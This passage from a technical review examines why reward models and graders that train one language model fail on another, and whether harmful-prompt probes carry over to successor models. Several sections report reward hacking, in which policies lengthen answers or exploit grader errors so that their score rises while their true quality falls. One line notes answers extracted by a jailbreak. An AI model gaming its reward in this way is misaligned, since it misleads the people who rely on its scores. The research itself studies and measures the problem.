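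The Llama-based reward models' unfamiliarity with Tulu's writing can't fully explain the failure, because they picked well among answers the same Tulu model wrote for the selection test. The trouble must come from something the selection test doesn't measure, such as overrated answers that the policy produces only during training. Another possible cause is low reward variance, meaning that the scores for one prompt's answers are too close together to guide training.

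Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the writing of the model they started from. They had reward models rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models with the same starting model ranked its answers, or those of its close relatives, higher than the other reward models did. In training, this bias could pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers, but Malik and colleagues didn't test this.

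The "different lineage" in this experiment is closely related to the policy's, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base. The researchers only tried reward models that share the policy's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. That excluded their Qwen-based reward models. They also didn't use the Llama-based reward models to train a Llama policy. If those reward models had worked well there, the mismatch would clearly be the cause of the poor results. Without that run, it's possible that they work poorly for training any policy.

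### The recipe or the finished checkpoint

Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model (its data and training settings) in their own training setup instead of downloading the finished checkpoint. The matched pair in the table supports this, since the same recipe produced a useful reward model when it started from Tulu and a nearly useless one from Llama. Parts of a recipe also carry over to other starting models. Combining the two preference collections gave a higher benchmark average than either alone for all five of the smaller starting models on which they tried all three options.

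The same experiment gives less reason to expect the best recipe to train the best policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark was trained with a much higher learning rate and three passes through the data, but its policy did almost as well as the one from the recipe that scored 67.9. For this policy, matching the starting model and the prompts mattered far more than improving the benchmark score.

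A reward model's training recipe also includes the answers that people or other models compared. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports tests with Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and reward models that all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the reward model was trained on pairs of the policy's own answers, the policy trained with it had a win rate of 26.8%. With pairs written by Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the win rate was 22.4%, and the score on a separate health benchmark fell from 0.304 to 0.280. Gemini's answers were better but less useful for training the reward model, probably because the policy doesn't write like Gemini. Using both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the health score unchanged. GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the win rate, so the extra wins may reflect its preferences more than better answers.

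A reward model doesn't always need to share an origin with the policy it trains. Chang and colleagues, the Amazon team behind Rufus-Air, improved a GLM model's creative writing with a downloaded checkpoint built on Qwen3-8B. The checkpoint ranked sixth among the top reward models that Malik and colleagues list. The team subtracted a penalty for length from the reward, which blocks one common way of exploiting it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, used a Llama-based checkpoint from the same series to train two Qwen policies, with smaller and less consistent gains. For the stronger policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.0% to 51.7%, while the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 31.9% to 30.2%. Neither team compared the downloaded checkpoint with a reward model built from its own policy, so the results don't show how much such a model would have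 added.

The size of the reward model also matters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same training method for each. The policy trained with the largest did best on Arena-Hard and scored about three points higher in maths than the policy trained with the smallest. With the smallest, the policy earned more reward partly by writing longer answers. A higher score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to a better policy. The reward model's vulnerability to such exploits explained more of the difference between policies than its RewardBench score did.

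### When the better judge is the worse trainer

Newer reward models are often language models that read two answers and write a verdict. Some write out their reasoning first, which usually makes the verdict more accurate. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether it also makes them better for training other models. They built judges from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained "answer-only" judges on labelled examples to give the verdict directly, and used reinforcement learning to train "thinking" judges to reason first.

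The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on Reddit votes for stories. It agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it had not trained on. They used its verdicts to train the smaller judges and later to rate the policies. They trained each policy with online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly wrote two stories for one prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and an update made stories like it more likely.

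At every size, thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often than answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human stories. But when the judges were used for training, answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and in five of them the uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero. The comparison that went the other way used the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters.

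Even among versions of one judge, the more accurate version could train a worse policy. A thinking judge with 4 billion parameters reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. In another comparison, the policy trained by a finished thinking judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained by the original Qwen3 model, which had no training as a judge, was rated 542. Anyone choosing between those two judges by accuracy or by the policy's peak rating would have missed the later decline.

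However, the ratings come from a learned judge that also gives answer-only verdicts, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges used in training. Raychev and colleagues checked two of the eight comparisons with a different, larger Qwen3 judge. On the usual Elo scale, the reference judge's ratings imply that the answer-only policies should win about 69% and 82% of direct comparisons. With the second judge, they won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). These lower win rates raise doubt about how much of the reversal is a real difference in quality, though the samples are too small to settle it. In one of the two comparisons, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The reasoning and answer-only judges also differed in training method, so the study doesn't establish that reasoning itself does the harm.

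### Step-by-step graders and unfamiliar solutions

A process reward model grades each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Developers commonly train one by taking a partial solution, having a language model (the generator) complete it many times, and recording how often the final answer is right. The reward model learns to predict this success rate. It can then guide a search that extends several partial solutions and drops the ones with low scores.

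The success rate depends on who finishes the solution. A strong generator might complete a half-finished proof 80% of the time and a weak one 30%. The grader sees only the text, so it can't tell which generator will continue. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the resulting error as a sum. Let r(c) be the grader's score for the partial solution c, q₁(c) the success rate of the generator behind its training data, and q₂(c) that of the generator now using it. Then

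r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)].

More or better training data from the original generator can shrink only the first bracket. In the example, a perfect grader for the strong generator returns 0.8, which is still off by 0.5 for the weak one.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured this error by having the generators in use complete partial maths solutions repeatedly and comparing their success rates with the scores of two public graders. Both graders tended to overestimate the success rates, especially for weaker generators and for problems harder than those in the graders' training data. Qiao and colleagues later found the same bias in a grader for problems with images when a 2-billion-parameter generator completed the solutions. When the generator was not changed, the errors on familiar problems centred on zero.

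Optimism matters when the score decides how much computing to spend. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, reaching a probability C of at least one success takes

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For C = 95%, a grader that returns 0.8 calls for two attempts. If the true probability is 0.3, nine are necessary, and two give only a 51% chance of success.

Picking the best answer is less sensitive because only the order of the scores matters, as Park and colleagues point out. If every solution is equally overrated, the same one still wins. But the order can also change between generators. Suppose a strong generator completes an elegant but difficult approach 90% of the time and a plodding one 70%, while a weak generator manages 20% and 60%. A grader trained on the strong generator would then favor the difficult approach, even though the weak generator is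 more likely to succeed with the plodding one.

Two papers had reported problems of this kind in 2024. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* reports that PRM800K, a public set of human labels for steps in GPT-4's solutions, was of little use for grading solutions from Google's PaLM 2 models, probably because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 wrote different solutions. The researchers used success rates from their own model instead. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, a grader trained on a Mistral model's solutions helped a DeepSeek maths model less than it helped the Mistral model. Another grader, trained on DeepSeek solutions, still raised a stronger generator's accuracy by more than 4%, although that generator sometimes exploited the grader's errors.

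Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, using graders from four public series to guide two generators on competition maths. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, search guided by the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow graders did worse than taking the most common final answer, which needs no grader. The Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math graders kept improving the results as the search grew.

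Lineage alone doesn't explain these results. Both RLHFlow graders were built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on solutions from Mistral and DeepSeek models, yet they graded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions badly. The Qwen2.5-Math graders were trained on Qwen solutions but worked well for Llama, so a strong grader can overcome a mismatch. Liu and colleagues note that a grader built from a Qwen maths model and trained on PRM800K generalises better than graders based on Mistral or Llama, even though the same labels had been little use for PaLM 2.

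Length is one visible cause of bad grades. The training solutions from Mistral averaged 237 tokens and those from DeepSeek 333. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the grader trained on the Mistral data gave high scores to short solutions and steered the search to wrong answers, while the one trained on the DeepSeek data steered it to correct ones. Bad grades hurt search more than best-of-N selection because a bad grade early on removes a solution before it is finished.

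Developers can correct the scores as Park and colleagues did, by having the new generator complete a sample of partial solutions and refitting the grader's last layer to the generator's success rates. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a more flexible correction that further reduces the errors, including on problems harder than those in the calibration set. Both methods need fresh data from the new generator. Qiao and colleagues instead combine several graders and give more weight to the lower scores. This counters the graders' tendency to score too high, and developers don't need to know how weak the generator is to use it.

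A frozen grader can train a policy as the only source of reward if the generator doesn't change. In *rePIRL* (2026), a grader built from Qwen3-4B-Base trained a fresh copy of that model on new maths problems, without any check of the final answers. The policy did about as well as one rewarded for correct answers. This is a successful relearning test for a language model, but the grader and the policy started from the same model.

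### Reward models that change with the policy

Several methods from 2026 keep the reward model from becoming outdated by updating it during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes one that alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using new preference labels for the current policy's answers. It did better than training on a fixed set of labels. Updating the reward model doesn't guarantee stable training, though. Earlier methods of this kind collapsed after a number of batches, and the new one needed an extra term in the policy update to prevent this.

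Such a reward model stays up to date with the policy it accompanies, but may become less useful for any other. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoRS*. Their reward consists of written criteria, a language model that applies them, and rules for combining the results. Every five training steps, an AI agent looks for faults in how the reward scored recent answers and proposes changes. The method tests these changes on the same answers and keeps the best version, or the old one if none is better.

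After the full run, the researchers took the final version and used it, frozen, to train the policy again from the beginning.

| Reward used in training | Writing score | Roleplay score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Simple fixed criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Updated during training | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final version, frozen from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

In roleplay, training with the updated reward raised the score by almost five points, but training with its frozen final version left the policy slightly worse than before. In writing, the frozen version did no better than the simple criteria the updating started from. The benefit came from the sequence of rewards, much as the first agents in McKinney and colleagues' experiments benefited from earlier rewards that a later agent didn't receive. The final criteria addressed faults that appeared late in training, but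 a policy makes different mistakes at the start. Li and colleagues conclude that even a comprehensive reward can't replace the updating, so the whole process has to be run again for each new policy.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with their own updating method, which uses no new labels. For each prompt, the method uses the reward model to estimate the average score of the current policy's answers. It counts answers clearly above that estimate as good and those clearly below as bad, then trains the reward model to separate them further. The researchers then used the updated reward model to train a fresh policy.

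For the stronger of the two policies, training with the original reward model gave a length-adjusted win rate of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Updating the reward model during training gave 53.3%, and training a fresh policy with the updated version gave 54.2%. The corresponding rates for the weaker policy were 16.3%, 17.9% and 20.2%. The reward model's average over six benchmarks also rose, from 76.0 to as much as 77.3. In this case, the updated reward model was still useful outside the run in which it was updated.

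The size of the changes may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues made small adjustments to a general reward model, while Li and colleagues rewrote criteria to fix particular faults. Training a reward model on its own scores can also reinforce its mistakes. If it overrates an answer, the training treats that answer as good and pushes its score higher. The method keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's current answers but adds no outside information about which of them are good.

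Wang and colleagues also don't report using a reward model updated with one of their policies to train the other. That test would show whether the improvement depends on the policy, but it would be difficult to run with some reward model designs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that receives feedback from the policy during training, and according to Wang and colleagues this feedback consists of the policy's internal activations. Such a reward model is tied to one model's activations, as a probe is.

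## Why a reward model that teaches one language model fails another

A policy learns from the differences between the scores of its own answers. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, training makes little progress, even if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly. Another policy may write answers to which the same reward model gives clearly different scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved several versions of this claim in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and tested them on small language models.

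### Ranking answers and separating them

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground-truth reward. It depends on where the pairs come from. On-policy accuracy is measured on answers sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy accuracy is measured on answers from other sources, as in benchmarks.

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are. For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy writes the answer y, and let V(x) be the average reward of the policy's answers. Then

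Var(x) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − V(x)]²,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Answers that the policy almost never writes add very little to it.

Accuracy ignores how far apart a reward model scores the answers. Suppose three equally likely answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a reward model scores them 0.501, 0.5 and 0.499. Its accuracy is 100%, but the variance of its scores is less than a millionth, compared with 0.17 for the true rewards. Rescaling the scores restores the variance if the reward model compresses them equally on every prompt. If it compresses them only on some prompts, those prompts still provide a weaker signal than the rest. Scaling up all the rewards also amplifies the noise in the training updates, and it did not change the results in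 preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues.

For best-of-N sampling, the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible choice. Low variance in those scores could therefore explain why some of Malik and colleagues' reward models picked answers well but barely improved a policy.

### Why a small spread slows training

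Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The mathematics is easiest for a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for every answer to every prompt. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Leaving aside a constant factor and the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

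π(y|x) [r(x, y) − V(x)].

The rate is small if the answer is rare or if its score is close to the average. The squares of these rates add up to at most Var(x), because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability itself. The gradient, which sets the speed of training, is therefore never longer than the square root of Var(x).

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already shown that the gradient nearly vanishes for real language models too when a prompt's rewards have little spread. The same happens with PPO. Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't solve this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little spread still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

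A gradient that is small at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the training objective shrink together with the gradient. The slope can't steepen fast, so the policy stays close to where it began. Their Theorem 1 turns this into a minimum training time. Let t be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by a fixed amount γ. Then

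t ≥ C × (average of Var(x) over the training prompts)^(−1/3),

where C depends on γ, the maximum answer length, the drift penalty and how strongly the policy's parameters affect its outputs. The bound holds for any language model that writes one token at a time, and it applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. If the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time rises tenfold. For a tabular policy the exponent is −1/2, and the minimum rises about 32-fold.

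High reward variance doesn't guarantee fast training, because the theorem only sets a minimum training time. That minimum could fall if the parameters' influence on the outputs grew a lot during training, though Razin and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments.

Theorem 2 shows, for tabular policies only, that a more accurate reward model does not always train a policy faster. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but raises the true reward much faster. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all the others and misorders the rest, so the policy moves straight to the good answer, provided it already produces that answer reasonably often. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so at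 nearly every level some reward models train a policy quickly and others hardly train it at all.

### Two policies with opposite needs

Theorem 3, which also assumes tabular policies, is the most directly relevant to reuse. It describes two reward models and two families of starting policies, where all the policies have the same average true reward. Training with each reward model is fast for one family and arbitrarily slow for the other.

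An example with three possible outputs shows why a reward model can teach one language model and fail another. Suppose outputs A and B are good, with a true reward of 1, and output C is bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model r gives A a reward of 1 and B and C a reward of 0, while r′ gives B a reward of 1 and A and C a reward of 0. When a reward model gives 1 to a single output and 0 to the rest, and the language model produces that output with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p).

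| Starting policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Variance under r | Variance under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A and C | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Mostly B and C | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Both policies start with the same average true reward, 0.501. A benchmark that compared A with C and B with C would also give r and r′ the same score, since each gets one comparison right and ties on the other.

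For the policy that mostly writes A and C, we can solve the training equation without a drift penalty and find that the reward model r′ takes about 280 times as long as r to raise the true reward to 0.75. The theorem's minimum time, calculated from the variances alone, is only about 16 times higher for r′, so the actual gap in training time can be much wider than the gap between the minimums. If the probabilities of A and B are swapped, r is slower by the same factor of 280.

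The theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, but in real training developers estimate each gradient from a few sampled answers. A developer who sampled ten answers from the policy that mostly writes A and C would see no B 99% of the time, and r′ would then give all ten answers the same score. Theorems 2 and 3 also prove only that such reward models exist, so it would take experiments to find out whether the ones people download behave like this.

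### Seven rewards for one Pythia model

Razin and colleagues first varied the reward while keeping the starting policy fixed. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth so that they could measure true improvement without human judges.

The researchers trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, which served as the ground truth. The five differed in the share of prompts, from none to all, whose pairs came from the policy itself. Pairs for the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. The researchers made a sixth reward model, with perfect accuracy but low variance, by dividing the ground-truth scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The seventh reward was the ground truth.

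The researchers put all seven on a common scale by dividing each reward by its standard deviation across all prompts and sampled answers. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a reward's total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, which is the part a policy can learn from.

| Reward | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
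| 100% of prompts with on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark made of UltraFeedback answers would rank the five trained reward models almost in reverse order of their on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score from the reward model rises while its true reward falls.

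The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. During roughly the first full pass through the prompts (two epochs), even training on the ground truth did worse than training on one of the learned approximations. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where the true reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward and could start to fall. Policies trained on the accurate rewards had also drifted less from the starting model when they reached a given true reward.

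After one epoch, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement. The average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs, had a correlation of 0.94, while accuracy alone had a correlation of −0.40. The last correlation is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance.

These correlations come from at most seven rewards, and the one for variance was much weaker when the researchers repeated the analysis with the smaller Pythia-1B. In four variations of the set-up, variance alone had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with true improvement. Combining it with accuracy gave 0.73 to 0.89 in three of them but only 0.29 in the fourth, where the researchers had fine-tuned the starting policy on the same data as the reward models. All five trained reward models then had similar variances, so variance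 was little help in distinguishing them.

### Four public reward models

In the second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used public reward models chosen to cover a wide range of scores on the original RewardBench. They used each one to train three policies of about a billion parameters. Two of the policies came from the same base model, Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers had fine-tuned one themselves on UltraFeedback, and the other was the released "Instruct" version. The last three columns give the increase in true reward, averaged over three runs.

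| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for the fine-tuned Llama policy but had the lowest average for the Instruct version, although both policies come from the same base model. The top-ranked model on RewardBench was best only for the Instruct version. Choosing it for Pythia-1B would have lost about 16% of the available improvement.

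RM-Gemma-2B shows that choosing the reward model with the highest variance can fail. It had the highest variance for all three policies, and its own score rose the most in training, as the theory predicts. But it never produced the largest true improvement, and for Pythia-1B it produced by far the smallest. Its on-policy accuracy was only 64% to 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three reward models, and much of what the policy learned from it was not an improvement under the ground truth. Conversely, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four on Pythia-1B but gave the largest average improvement there, just ahead of RM-Tulu-V2-8B.

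The ranking was more stable for larger policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which ranked first on the leaderboard, gave the highest average with all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, but for the Instruct version its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

The training algorithm can also affect how well a reward model works. Razin and colleagues ran these experiments with RLOO, a relative of PPO that takes less compute, then repeated the ones on smaller policies with GRPO, another common method. For the fine-tuned Llama policy, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly first with RLOO but had the lowest average with GRPO, though the differences among the four GRPO results were within the noise. A reward model validated with one policy may therefore need another test even if only the algorithm changes.

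### Errors that only some policies run into

Training can also be slow even when reward variance starts high. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, describe a policy that often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes the best one. For example, the best answer might have a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, the mediocre answer a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9, and a bad answer a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.09. Training on the true reward first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer, because its reward is above average and the policy writes it often. The reward variance then drops sharply and progress stalls.

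Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The initial variance falls from 0.27 to 0.04, but the policy reaches the best answer sooner because it now moves there directly. Shang and colleagues prove that this advantage can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough. The error only helps a policy that starts out this way, since one that already prefers the best answer would not be drawn to the mediocre answer first.

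Rule-based rewards can depend on the starting policy in the same way. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When the model earned half a point for each constraint it met, it sometimes learned only the one it already met more often. Rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. When it initially met the two about equally often, either reward tended to work.

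They also prove that a wrong score does little harm if the starting policy almost never writes the answer it applies to. A reward model can therefore have serious errors that never affected its original policy but would immediately affect a new one that often writes the overrated answers. The starting probability that the proof permits for such an answer shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee soon becomes very weak.

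To use this in evaluation, Shang and colleagues changed which mistakes count against a reward model's accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a rejected answer scores at least as high as the preferred one. Their "harm-aware" accuracy ignores the error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward, since training would usually make those answers less likely anyway. The same reward model can therefore have different harm-aware accuracy for different policies on the same pairs.

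They tested this measure with 13 reward models and four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. It usually predicted true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Both measures were much less predictive when the researchers calculated them on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. No available formula seems able to reliably pick the best reward model before training.

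### Checking samples from the new policy

A leaderboard gives a reward model one score, regardless of which policy it will train. In all of Razin and colleagues' comparisons, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had an off-policy accuracy of 83.8%, because it was always measured on the same UltraFeedback answers. On the answers of the three smaller policies, its accuracy was 70.0%, 73.7% and 75.8%. A fixed set of answers also can't be used to measure how much the reward model's scores vary across a particular policy's answers, and it contains none of the mistakes that only that policy makes.

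Measuring reward variance and on-policy accuracy takes few resources compared with a training run. Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers from the starting policy for each of 500 prompts and scored them with each reward model. The variance can be calculated from these scores without any labels. On-policy accuracy also requires a person, or a trusted stronger judge, to pick the better of two sampled answers.

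The check is better for rejecting a reward model than for choosing the best one. The Pythia-2.8B reward model trained without on-policy pairs would have looked doubtful because it had the lowest variance and on-policy accuracy of the five, despite having the highest off-policy accuracy. The check would also have shown RM-Gemma-2B's low accuracy on all three smaller policies. But neither variance nor on-policy accuracy would have identified GRM-Gemma-2-2B as the best choice for Pythia-1B.

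A developer who uses a reward model to select answers, rather than to train on them, can test its selections directly. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studies reward models for image captions and recommends measuring how well a reward model picks the best sample from the developer's own policy. Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs, with verified labels, improved its selection of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would have rejected the better version.

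Samples from the starting policy also aren't representative of the answers it will write later in training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this matters even with unlimited preference data. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, fitting it means accepting some errors so that it is more accurate on the most common answers. As the policy changes, other answers become common and a different fit would be best. A developer can repeat the check on samples from later checkpoints to see whether on-policy accuracy is falling, but each repetition needs new labels.

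## Probes carried over to a model's successors

Unlike a reward model, a probe is tied to the activations of one model. It is most likely to carry over to a successor, which starts from the same weights. Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to eight successors. AUC hardly changed, although further training had rotated the direction between harmless and harmful prompts by as much as 35°. Other researchers found larger losses in performance when the probe read activations at the position where the model forms its answer. They also found that the original alarm thresholds no longer suited the successor, even where AUC stayed the same.

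### Fitting a probe and applying it unchanged

To fit a probe, Tsatsos ran a base model on labelled prompts and recorded the activations after one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. This gives a vector of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. Some of these numbers are always much larger than others, so the next step standardises them, subtracting each number's mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression then chooses the weights w and the offset b so that

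P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

comes out high for the unsafe training prompts and low for the safe ones, where x is the standardised vector. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit from following accidents of a small dataset.

An unchanged probe keeps its original layer, weights, offset, means and standard deviations, and only the activations come from the successor. Computing new means on the successor would make the test easier, because it would cancel any shift that affects all prompts alike.

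The four base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each had two successors. One was a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The other was a chat model from the base model's developer, trained to follow instructions. Tsatsos gave all the models the prompts without chat formatting, so that a base model and its successors processed the same tokens.

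The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing some types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to match them. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so the probe could not benefit from having learned the test group's vocabulary.

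### Four base models and eight successors

The table lists the AUC of the base model's probe on the base model and on each successor, the AUC of a native probe trained on each successor, and the angle by which the separating direction turned.

| Successor | Probe on base model | Same probe on successor | Native probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
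| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

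Moving the probe changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027, and it rose in five of the eight cases. The native probes still did slightly better every time. Retention was between 92% and 98%.

Tsatsos repeated the comparison on OR-Bench, which was not used in training. This set contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, but a probe could gain AUC on the new model and still score well below a native probe. The largest gain took the probe from 0.702 on Qwen2.5-14B to 0.755 on its chat version, where a native probe reached 0.815. The chat model separated the two kinds of prompt more clearly than the base model did, and the old probe picked up less than half of the improvement. Its retention was 81%, and for the Llama chat model it was only 77%. Comparing a probe's new score with its old one would have shown the gains but not the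 gap to a native probe.

With 450 training prompts, Tsatsos can't rule out small losses on XSTest. The interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes losses of up to 0.045 and is probably too narrow, because the eight rounds of testing share most of their training prompts. Agreement across four model families and two prompt sets is better evidence than any single interval.

The results also don't cover successors made by reinforcement learning alone. Tsatsos looked at three or four such checkpoints in a preliminary run and left them out because their activations were almost identical to the base models'. Trying a probe on them therefore doesn't test whether it still works after a model's activations have changed substantially.

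*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes probes trained to predict a base model's answers to questions about people and other entities. When the same probes were applied to the chat version, which normally refuses some of these questions, their predictions often correlated strongly with the answers that a jailbreak extracted.

### How a direction can turn without hurting the probe

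The rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. Tsatsos uses "safety direction" for the arrow in each model from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. A 35° rotation sounds like it would seriously damage a probe, because the probe's direction is fixed.

A probe can work as well on a successor as on the base model even if the direction between the two class averages has changed. In an invented example with only two activations, the class averages in the base model lie 2 units apart along the first activation, and both activations have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A probe that uses only the first activation has an AUC of 0.92. Suppose further training leaves this gap unchanged and adds a gap of 1.4 along the second activation. The direction between the averages rotates by 35°, but the probe's scores and AUC stay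 the same because it gives the second activation no weight.

A native probe would use both activations. The class averages are now √(2² + 1.4²) = 2.44 apart, which gives it an AUC of 0.96. The old probe captures 2/2.44 = 82% of that distance, which is the cosine of 35°. In general, if both classes form round clouds of equal spread, a probe at an angle θ to the successor's safety direction captures a fraction cos θ of the separation a native probe would find. The angle therefore measures how far the old probe falls short of a native one, but not whether the old probe got worse. That depends on whether the gap between the averages grew as it turned. If the gap had turned but stayed at 2, the old probe's AUC would have dropped to 0.88.

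Even then, the cosine falls slowly at first. If a native probe has an AUC of 0.93, a transferred probe would still have an AUC of 0.89 at 35° from it and 0.77 at 60°, and would fall to chance only at 90°.

On the distilled models, the carried-over probes kept on average 88% to 98% of the native probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts from the cosines. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lay in directions the probe gives no weight, but calls the pattern exploratory because it rests on four families and didn't appear consistently in the chat models.

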